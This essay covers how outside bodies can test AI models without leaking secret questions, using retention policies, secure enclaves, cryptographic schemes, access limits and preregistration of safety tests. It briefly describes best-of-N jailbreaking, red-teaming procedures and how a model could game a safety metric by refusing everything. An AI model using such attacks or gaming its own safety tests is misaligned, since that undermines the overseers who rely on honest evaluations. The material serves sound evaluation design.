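On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted model Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic required all prompts to the model and its answers to be stored for at least 30 days, both on its own platform and on the cloud platforms that resell its models. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* made no exception for customers with zero-retention agreements, who could keep those terms only by staying with older models.

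ARC Prize declined to run its semi-private tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the foundation said it would publish verified results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will succeed. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one message at a time. To find such patterns, Anthropic needs to compare many prompts, so somebody has to store them for a while.

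By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read one under controlled conditions, for instance after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a longer period.

These precautions would probably protect a grid puzzle better than a safety test, because a prompt asking for help with a weapon would probably trigger an alarm and a puzzle probably would not. Anthropic's reviewers would then be most likely to read the most sensitive questions, and the company would keep those questions longest. An evaluator who rephrased one request many times to see whether the model still behaved safely would also look much like a best-of-N attacker.

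Both organisations had good reasons. ARC Prize could hardly waive a condition it imposed on every other provider, and Anthropic had a real threat to monitor. An exemption for a few named evaluators would have removed most of the conflict, with little downside for Anthropic because so few accounts would have needed it.

Anthropic changed its terms mainly because of pressure from paying customers. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the monitoring data in customer-controlled cloud storage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped develop it, and promises eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system is ready. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* calls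 the June policy an "unforced error", since OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero retention. However, The Stack reports that in August OpenAI had introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's new one.

The new system changes where the stored copy is, but Anthropic's software still has to read each question to answer it. In the November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default. Eligible customers can get zero retention only for a limited time and only for "their own internal business applications", and Anthropic may withdraw the option. It is unclear whether an outside body's test of Anthropic's model would qualify.

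ARC Prize did eventually test Fable 5, and lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none on ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's release date, so it doesn't show when the test took place or on what terms. Anthropic probably agreed to zero retention, given ARC Prize's general rule. Fable 5.2, which followed in November, has scores on all three versions.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites ARC Prize for a score of around 20% by "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize's table has no such result for Fable 5 or 5.1. The figure may come from the public games, which anyone can run without exposing secret test content.

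### Third parties and copies of the weights

A trusted third party could receive the weights from the developer and the questions from the evaluator, run the test and delete both, without showing either side the other's material. NIST does something close to this for face recognition, although it also holds the test images. For language models, the third party would need expensive computers and very good security, because a thief could take the weights and the questions at once.

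Evaluators can avoid the third party if they receive a copy of the weights and run the model themselves. If the weights are openly published, evaluators can download them. They can then protect their questions completely, study the model's internal calculations, and repeat a run under identical conditions.

Evaluators rarely get the weights of a closed model. Trask and colleagues write that some get them for high-stakes safety work, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret. Bucknall and colleagues write that developers are reluctant to share weights because training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars, a competitor could use stolen weights at once, and governments increasingly treat theft as a matter of national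 security.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator cannot read. It offers a way to run the model on the questions while keeping each side's material secret from the other. Trask and colleagues start from two risks of using a rented computer. The company that owns the computer could look at a customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer ordered and send back invented results.

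The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so even a technician with physical access to the memory would find only encrypted data.

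Encrypted memory is of little use if the software inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore need to know exactly which software is running. They find out through attestation, a signed hardware report on the contents of the enclave:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the application.
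2. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so the parties can encrypt their data in a form that only this enclave can open.
3. Each party checks the manufacturer's signature and looks for a random number that it supplied a moment earlier. Without that number, a dishonest operator could present an old report from a different session.
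4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to trust, and sends its data only if all of them match.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. To find that out, the parties need the software's source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. A single honest outsider can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash. The lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so for those the parties have to rely on the manufacturer.

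The test also requires code that either side may want to hide. The developer's inference code, which calculates answers from the weights, can reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's code can reveal how answers are marked. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions do simple operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and cannot send anything over a network. A reviewer does not learn what the hidden code calculates, but can be confident that it will not send the questions out of the enclave.

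### The Gemini pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the basic design in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. They ran GPT-2, an old model with public weights, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial tested the software and identified missing security features, but neither side had a valuable secret to protect.

The later pilot by Trask and colleagues used a commercial model and an unpublished safety test. They call the method "double-blind evaluation", though here the term refers to two organisations hiding assets from each other, and a marker could still know which model produced an answer. The procedure has seven steps:

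1. The developer and the evaluator agree to collaborate and prepare their material. In the pilot, Google DeepMind provided the weights and code of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) brought prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate reserve, which no model had processed before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
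2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. The pilot used Google Cloud, with one NVIDIA H100 (a processor for running AI models) and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation report and checks it, using OpenMined's program PySyft.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to work with. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
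5. Both parties send their real material to the enclave through encrypted connections.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden sections, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have agreed.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whichever party the two sides chose in advance, and shuts down.

AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its staff judged them outside the enclave. The choice of recipient in step 7 matters because an answer to a dangerous request often repeats the request, so a developer that received the full answers could reconstruct many of the questions.

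In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the same model on its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues published no scores from either test, so their paper gives evidence that such a test is feasible, but not about how safely Gemini behaved.

### What AVERI still had to trust

Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken more engineering than the project allowed, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the enclave. AVERI could not inspect all of that code or check it against the list of permitted functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but that part of the software lacked the main safeguard against hidden code sending the questions elsewhere.

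Attestation was also weaker than in the general design. Google publishes the source code and reference hashes of the operating system used in the enclave, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But the build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical file. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report.

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, assuming that company does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned both the computers and the model. A dishonest Google would have had several more ways to cheat than a neutral cloud company working with fully inspected code. There is no sign that Google used them, but Trask and colleagues' phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for this test. A future evaluator could ask for another company's cloud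 and attestation service, although the developer would then have to trust that company with its encrypted weights.

The team's makeup is another reason for caution. Fifteen of the thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and nine list OpenMined, whose software the pilot used. But they disclose the technical weaknesses, and AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute also took part. An attempt by independent security researchers to extract the prompts would test the method more convincingly.

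Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need at least thirteen H100s for its weights alone. Each processor would need its own protection, and the connections between them would need encryption. Trask and colleagues name this as their next milestone.

They put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, citing a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the processor. In their experience, the main delay now is the time people take to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. A custodian should consider that delay before using its reserve of prompts that no model has seen. If the enclave fails to keep those prompts secret, they lose what made them valuable.

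Even a flawless enclave would not prove that the developer had supplied the model it sells rather than a more cautious version. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. An enclave could calculate such an identifier by hashing the weights, but customers would still have to trust the developer to use the same weights in its public service.

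### Cryptography without trusted hardware

Cryptographers have tried to solve parts of the problem without relying on a chip's manufacturer. Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed publishing a test's questions with hashes of the correct answers. An evaluator can hash a model's answer and see whether it matches, while readers cannot look up the solutions. The developer still sees the questions, and the method works only when each answer has one exact form. It therefore suits factual tests of dangerous knowledge better than open conversations, in which a model can be safe or unsafe in many ways.

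In 2024 South, Camuto and colleagues used a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a calculation was done correctly, which can keep some of the inputs secret. A developer can use one to prove that a specific model achieved a stated score without revealing the model's weights. This would prevent the developer from inventing results or switching models during a test. But the developer has to run the model on the test questions to construct the proof, so it still sees them, and the published method uses public questions.

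Secure multi-party computation comes closer to what a custodian needs. In the classic example, two millionaires exchange encrypted values so that both learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Similarly, a developer and an evaluator could in principle compute a model's answers without any computer ever holding both the weights and the questions in readable form.

Encrypted testing is difficult for large models because they carry out billions of multiplications for each word they produce, and each multiplication takes much more computation when the numbers are encrypted. In 2024, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues presented TRUCE, a private testing system that offered both enclaves and cryptography, depending on how far the two sides trusted each other. The researchers described the overhead as negligible with enclaves and "tractable" with cryptography. For the largest commercial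 models, enclaves are the more practical choice for now.

### Time, permissions and technical information

A developer can leave the questions sealed and still make an outside test much less informative by limiting the evaluator's access, most obviously its time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that a short testing window left time for only one reasoning setting on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation ran the "High" setting and omitted "Max", which lets the model reason more before it answers. On ARC-AGI-2, where it had time for both, Max scored 90.4% and High 88.3%.

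Missing time can do more harm in a safety test because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 1,000, an evaluator who runs 500 independent conversations has a chance of

1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.39

of seeing it happen even once. With 3,000 conversations, the chance rises to about 0.95. An outside body that gets access a few days before a release may not be able to run, read and judge that many.

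Permissions also limit testing. Anthropic put automated filters in front of Fable 5 to catch prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. The API refused these prompts, while in Anthropic's own applications an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers could attribute them to the wrong model.

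*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 was allowed to answer the questions Fable 5 refused. When Vals counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, was available only to approved partners, so independent testers could not evaluate it.

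Filters make it harder to test whether a model's safe behaviour transfers to new situations. If a filter blocks a dangerous prompt, the evaluator learns that the filter works, but nothing about whether the model's safe behaviour has transferred. To test that, the evaluator needs the safety-trained model without the filters. A test of the complete product is still useful to customers, but it measures the model and filters together.

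Bucknall and colleagues also recommend giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that discourages harmful answers. Evaluators can use it to measure the worst the model can do, and can compare it with the normal version to see how much the safeguards achieve. Testing a transfer claim requires a closer comparison, with a second model that differs only in the safety training being examined, as in OpenAI's study of beneficial traits. Companies rarely offer such a model to the public, so an outsider can get it only if the developer cooperates.

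Evaluators classify access by how much of the model they can inspect. With black-box access, they see only its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access can extend to the weights and all the model's calculations. Each step allows a more efficient or more thorough test.

Next-token probabilities are a modest example. Before a language model produces a word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Suppose a safety question calls for a one-word answer and the model gives the unsafe word a probability of 30%. An evaluator who can read the probabilities learns this from one run. An evaluator who sees only the answers must estimate it from repeated runs, and after 100 runs the estimate would still have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Probabilities help less with long answers, because a safe or unsafe response can take many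 forms. Developers may also hesitate to release them, since outsiders can use them to infer details of a model's design.

Technical documents can matter as much as access to the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention a well-known demonstration in which GPT-4 drew a unicorn using TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing looks less remarkable given that programmers had posted many TikZ animals online, which may have been in the training data. A custodian needs the same kind of information to judge a transfer claim, but it may not need the full dataset if the developer lets it search the data for close matches. However, a search for known items would miss unexpected similarities.

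The custodian could run that search in an enclave without revealing its questions to the developer or copying the training data to its own computers. Trask and colleagues did not try this, and a full training dataset would be far larger than the material in their pilot. The 5% of special training material in OpenAI's study would be easier to start with.

Developers set their own conditions for access. They want confidentiality agreements, which ARC Prize signs where they apply, and they may restrict sensitive models to approved partners. Anthropic's retention rule also made monitoring a condition. In the enclave procedure, the developer must also review and approve the evaluator's code before the test can start. This protects the weights, but it also lets a developer block a test that it expects to fail. A developer that started the enclave can also switch it off during the test. The access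 agreement should therefore list the reasons for which a developer may reject code or stop a run, and should allow the custodian to publish every refusal and interruption along with the scores.

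## What has to be fixed before the test is run?

Even if a custodian keeps the questions secret and has full access to the model, the two sides can still disagree afterwards about what counts as success. Preregistration settles this in advance if the plan is specific enough for a stranger to run the test and reach the same verdict. A developer that registers only an intention to "test whether safety training generalises" can still choose the tasks, the measure and the pass mark after seeing the answers.

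### Registration before and after the test

Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register at step 3.2, after planning and before collecting any data. They submit their goals, methods and planned analysis to a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive details. At step 6.4, the last in the protocol, they add a final report and explain every departure from the plan.

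Evaluators sometimes have to depart from the plan they registered, for example when a provider withdraws the registered version of a model halfway through the test. If they explain the change, readers can judge whether the reason would have been just as good if the results had come out differently.

The protocol is looser between these two steps. At step 5.1, evaluators explore the data before they carry out the planned analysis. They may then revise the analysis or decide which data to exclude, as long as they document it. This is reasonable for a company choosing a customer-service chatbot, but in a disputed safety test it would let evaluators change choices that registration is supposed to fix in advance. A stricter rule would be to run the planned analysis first, publish its result, and label any later analysis as exploratory, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but doesn't test it.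 Carro and colleagues demonstrate their protocol on one hypothetical case and five existing studies that they recast in its format afterwards, so their examples don't show how well evaluators keep to such a plan.

A time stamp proves when somebody filed a plan, but not that the test came later. A developer could run the test, like the result, and then register a plan that predicts it. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers can prevent this by requiring small changes to the plan, since a finished test would no longer match it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. A sealed test set gives firmer protection, because the custodian can refuse to use any question until it receives the plan.

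### A plan for one transfer claim

Suppose that a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests in chat and says that the refusals carry over to tool-using tasks. In these tasks the model can act through other software, such as an email account or a payment system. Without the refusal training, the model carries out about 20% of the harmful requests. The developer expects the training to reduce this to 10%. Its registration could contain these entries:

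| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Refusal training on chat alone makes the model carry out fewer harmful requests in tool-using tasks |
| Model versions | One exact version with the refusal training and one that differs only in lacking it |
| Harness | The same system prompt, tools, memory, length limit and number of attempts for both versions |
| Test population | Harmful requests involving email, files, web browsing or payments, which the custodian draws at random |
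| Primary outcome | Share of tasks in which the model carries out the harmful request |
| Scoring rule | Two people apply a written definition, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | None; the custodian repeats a crashed run once and counts a second crash as unsafe |
| Sample size | 199 independent tasks for each version |
| Threshold for success | A lower unsafe rate for the trained version, with a two-sided *p*-value below 0.05 |
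| Publication | Both failure counts within 60 days of the test, whatever they are |

The claim has to be narrow enough for the test to contradict it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies, similarly asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, and which aspects they are leaving out, before they begin. Its guidance mainly concerns tests of capability and excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, so it does not cover the example here.

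Vaccaro asks for the model's exact version and the date of access, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. For a model with public weights, the plan should also include a hash of the weights and describe any rounding of them to save memory.

The developer should fix the model version before seeing the description of the test population. Otherwise it could use the weeks between registration and testing to train the model on similar tasks. The plan should also list the situations that the refusal training covered, so that the custodian can leave them out of the test.

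### Why the harness belongs in the plan

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of long puzzles with a simple harness and 90% with one that gives it a better memory of its earlier attempts.

Both scores would be genuine, and a developer that had not named the harness in advance could publish either one. The scores would differ by 30 percentage points, three times the ten-point difference that the developer in the example above expects from its refusal training.

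A change of harness may move a safety score by more or less than it moves a score on puzzles, which measure ability. But the harness can affect safety directly. If it requires a person to approve every payment, the model may never complete a fraudulent one. If it gives the model a better memory, the model may finish a long harmful task it would otherwise have abandoned. The test should normally use the harness that customers will use. If they will use several, the developer can register them all, along with a rule for combining the results, such as requiring the training to succeed under each one.

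Published results often lack this information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Different harnesses could explain some of the disagreements, but readers cannot check this without a record of the settings.

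### How many tasks does the claim need?

The figure of 199 tasks follows from the rates the developer expects and the risks of error it accepts. The 5% level is the test's false-positive rate. With 80% power, the test would detect a real fall from 20% to 10% four times out of five. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of tasks for each version:

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199.

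Here 0.15 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own tasks, 398 in all. A custodian with few tasks can give both versions the same ones. The plan should then name a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the tasks on which the two versions behave differently. The custodian would need about 80 tasks if the training removed half of the failures and added none, and about 200 if the two versions failed independently.

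Some developers make a different kind of claim, that their model did not fail at all. Suppose that it completes 300 independent tasks without a failure. A model that failed 1% of the time would produce such a clean result with a probability of

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05.

The result therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives this figure quickly by dividing three by the number of tasks. The result doesn't show that the rate is zero, since a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass all 300 about 74% of the time.

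Kaur calculates that reducing this 74% to 5% would take 2,995 tasks. The largest of the eight public test suites in the same paper has 2,100. Comparing two versions takes even more tasks when failures are rare. A custodian would need about 4,670 tasks for each version to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% at the example's power and significance level. Kaur's failure rates are assumptions, because few developers publish real ones, but anyone can repeat the calculation with a different rate.

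These limits apply only to the kind of task in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may be closer than the queries are to what attackers write. But if a model has no failures on one kind of prompt, that sets no limit on its failures on another kind unless there is a separate reason to expect the two to be similar.

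### Near-duplicate tasks

The figures of 199 and 300 assume that the tasks are independent, but test writers often produce many tasks from one template by changing a name or an amount of money. A model that refuses to forward one stolen password will probably refuse nine slightly different requests to do the same, so the ten tasks together provide little more information than one.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect. If each template produces *m* tasks and the results within a template have a correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is

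1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten tasks per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The custodian divides the number of tasks by 1.9 to find roughly how many independent tasks they are equivalent to. The 199 tasks are equivalent to about 105, which lowers the power of the test from 80% to about 53%. The custodian would need about 380 tasks to restore 80% power. The 300 clean tasks are equivalent to about 158, so they only show that the failure rate is below about 1.9%.

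A correlation of 0.1 is mild. If all ten tasks from a template always had the same result, 300 tasks would provide only as much information as 30 independent tasks, and a clean result would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Kaur points out that the design effect is only an approximation for this purpose and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. The plan should give the number of templates as well as the number of tasks, and name the method that will account for the correlation.

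A plan should also specify whether the evaluators will count prompts, answers or whole conversations, since results can be confusing when a model answers the same prompt several times. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. That number would have been more useful to users, who receive individual answers.

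### Scoring and exclusions

In the example, the primary outcome is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. A model could do well on this measure by refusing everything or by being too incompetent to finish a task. The developer should therefore also register a set of harmless tasks and a limit on how much worse the trained version may do on them.

The scoring rule has to cover awkward cases. For example, a model might write a fraudulent email, save it as a draft and then decline to send it. Sensible people could disagree about whether this is unsafe, and an evaluator who already knows the totals may prefer the answer that helps one side. If a language model does the scoring, Vaccaro asks researchers to register its exact version, its instructions, and what they will do when it refuses to judge an answer. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should also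 compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample.

Scoring errors make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose an automated judge catches 90% of unsafe completions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A true fall from 20% to 10% would appear as a fall from 22% to 13.5%, and the test would need about 316 tasks for each version rather than 199.

Excluding even a few tasks can change the verdict. Suppose the version without refusal training fails 40 of its 199 tasks. The trained version fails 22, and another eight of its runs crash before the end.

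| Treatment of the eight crashes | Failures of the trained version | Two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 22 of 199 | 0.01 |
| Leave them out | 22 of 191 | 0.02 |
| Count them as unsafe | 30 of 199 | 0.19 |

The developer could defend any of these rules. A crashed run did no harm, but it might have if it had continued. The strict rule in the example also gives the developer a reason to fix its software before the test. Most importantly, the two sides should choose a rule before they know which version crashes more often.

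### The threshold for success

With 199 tasks per version and 40 failures by the version without refusal training, the difference is statistically significant if the trained version fails 25 tasks or fewer, a fall in the failure rate of about 7.5 percentage points. If a regulator required the observed fall to be at least the ten points the developer promised, a model with a true improvement of exactly ten points would fail the test about half the time, because chance makes the observed improvement too small about as often as too large. A developer that accepts such a threshold should use more tasks or expect a larger effect.

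The threshold should also depend on what a wrong decision would cost. Suppose that a regulator considers it equally likely that a model fails in 1% of cases or in 0.5%. It regards releasing the worse model as 100 times as costly as delaying the better one. On Kaur's reasoning, the regulator should approve the model only if the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of at least 100. A clean result on *n* tasks favours it by a factor of

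(0.995 / 0.99)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which reaches 100 after 915 tasks. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator would need 9,204. The cost ratio and the starting odds are judgments, and registration forces the regulator to make them before it can see which values would favour the model.

The developer can also register secondary outcomes, such as separate failure rates for email and payments. These may help explain the main result, but the developer should agree in advance that success on a secondary outcome cannot make up for failure on the primary one.

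### What if the claim fails?

A failed test can mean that the training did not transfer or that the test was too small to detect the effect. If the trained version fails 30 tasks and the other version fails 40, the observed fall in the failure rate is five points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about two points to a fall of about twelve. These results don't support the developer's claim, but they don't refute it either, because the interval includes a fall of ten points.

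The plan should contain the wording for reporting a success, a refutation and an inconclusive result. It should also specify whether the developer may try again, because a developer that keeps repeating an inconclusive test will eventually succeed by chance. One solution is to allow a single repeat with new tasks and publish both results together.

Failure should also have a practical consequence. In the example, the developer could agree to withdraw the transfer claim from its system card, or to keep human approval for payments until a new version passes. Without such a commitment, a developer could publish a poor result in an appendix and release the product as planned.

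### Pilot runs and prompt variants

Vaccaro wrote her template for researchers who use AI agents as participants in behavioural experiments, but the same problems arise in safety tests. Trying another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can vary the prompt, the model, the settings and the rule for reading the answers, and they rarely report in the published paper how many combinations they tried before the final one.

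To demonstrate the problem, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an initial number influence a later estimate. The experiment used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of initial number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, 2,430 in all. The usual index of anchoring is between 0.3 and 0.6 for people, but here it ranged from below zero, an effect in the opposite direction, to above one. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent, humanlike anchoring, or picked others and reported none.

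Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between models and questions rather than noise. Even so, a reader who sees three of the 2,430 results needs to know how the researcher chose them.

Vaccaro's main addition to an ordinary registration is a history of the pilot runs, in which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the final hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often legitimate. If the final test uses new and independent tasks, its false-positive rate for the chosen prompt is still 5%. But the result may hold only for that prompt, so readers should know about the other fourteen. If the final test reuses the pilot tasks, the developer largely knows the result already and the registration has little value. A sealed test set avoids this because the developer has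 to run its pilots on other tasks.

The template also allows plans with several stages. A researcher can register that the test will include more background information if a pilot model answers fewer than 20% of the items correctly, and that harder items will replace the easy ones if the model answers more than 90% correctly. A safety evaluator could use a similar rule to adjust the difficulty of its tasks. To check robustness, researchers list every prompt or model in advance and report the results from all of them.

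Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone who distrusts the result can run another. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a result without disclosing the search, and that busy reviewers seldom try the alternatives. Her reply is stronger for sealed safety tests, because outsiders cannot repeat them until the custodian releases the questions.

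A dishonest developer can still lie about its pilots. In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to log each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a log would be harder to invent afterwards than a single number. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration and pilot runs in their general framework for reporting evaluations. Their public database collects only information likely to appear in published documents, so they leave both to linked registries.

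### Can red teaming be planned?

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. They cannot write down their prompts in advance, because they adapt each one to the model's previous answers. Carro and colleagues consider their protocol a poor fit for purely exploratory work.

However, evaluators can plan the search without knowing what it will find. They can register the number of teams, how they recruit them, the hours and computing power each team gets, its access to the model, and the kinds of harm it will look for. They also need a stopping rule, because a developer that can end the search whenever it likes can stop after three days without findings and report that nobody found anything.

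It is especially important to fix what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that a tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. An independent repeat needs a different tester or a fresh start, with no shared information. Suppose ten independent teams each spend 20 hours on a model and none gets it to carry out a harmful payment. This result shows with 95% confidence only that another such team would succeed less than about 26% of the time, even if the ten teams sent thousands of prompts between them.

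A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if the attackers were not very good. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which the teams attack a model that is known to be unsafe. Suppose that a team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptably safe ones 10% of the time. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. If the team instead broke 85% of safe models, one failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five independent failures would provide slightly less evidence than the first team's single failure. Evaluators should measure both rates where they can, although it is hard to find a model that everyone agrees is safe enough for the comparison.

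Red teams will also find problems that nobody listed in the plan. Evaluators should report these as exploratory, but that does not make them less serious. If testers can reproduce a harmful action, they have proved that the model is capable of it, whether or not they registered the attack. Registration matters when somebody estimates how common the problem is or claims that new training has fixed it. To test such a claim, evaluators can write new tasks of the same kind and register a second test.

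### Forecasting the results

A developer that understands why its safety training works should be able to predict where it will fail. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes testing this with prediction evaluations, in which the developer forecasts how its model will behave on tests it has not run and a judge compares the forecasts with the results.

In Chan's main example, a regulator must approve a model before its release. The developer submits the model along with results from its own tests, and the regulator builds a wider set of tests for the same kinds of task. The developer's staff then work in a monitored place where they cannot run these tests. They read a detailed description of each test and submit a prediction of whether the model will succeed. If the predictions are little better than guesses, the regulator can demand more testing, require closer monitoring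 or block the release.

The score needs a sensible baseline. Suppose the developer answers 40 yes-or-no questions about whether the model will behave safely, and it does so in 36 cases. Someone who writes "safe" every time would get 36 right without understanding anything about the model. A developer who got 26 right would do worse than that, even though someone tossing a coin would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Another option is to ask the developer to predict a failure rate for each kind of task. In the earlier example, the predictions could be 5% for email and 15% for payments, and the judge could measure how far each one was from the result.

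A developer that overestimates the safety of its model may cause more harm than one that underestimates it. But if the regulator punishes only overestimates, developers will predict failure on every test. Chan therefore proposes that the regulator also assess the reasoning behind the forecasts.

Chan is unsure whether the method is worth the effort. A developer could instead run more tests without predicting the results, and if the model passed them all, the evidence might be good enough even if some results were surprising. Prediction may also be so difficult that every developer does badly, and then the scores would not help a regulator tell them apart. These are fair doubts about using forecasts to decide which models to approve. For a transfer claim, though, a forecast takes little extra work once a sealed test exists, and it shows whether the developer can predict where the safe behaviour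 stops.

Forecasting requires the custodian to reveal some information about the tests. A detailed description of each test helps the developer make a meaningful prediction, but also helps it train later models for the same tests. The custodian can describe the kinds of task without showing individual items, or use tests it plans to retire.

### Public registration or private deposit?

A public plan lets outsiders criticise a weak measure before the test and notice if a result never appears. But a plan for a safety test may describe ways to obtain dangerous help from a model, or reveal a product that its developer has not announced. Other developers can also learn from it what to prepare for. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to register privately and share the plan only with a secure third party or a review board.

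| Form of registration | What outsiders see before the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration | The whole plan | Developers and attackers can use the details |
| Public entry with a sealed plan | Title, date, publication deadline and hash of the plan | The public cannot criticise the plan in advance |
| Private deposit | Nothing | A plan and its bad result can disappear together |

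On its own, private deposit offers little protection against selective reporting, because a developer could deposit several plans and reveal only the one that succeeded. A public entry with a sealed plan prevents this if the registry numbers every entry and publishes a notice when a deadline passes without a report. An independent reviewer should also read the sealed plan before the test, since the plan's hash doesn't show whether it is any good.

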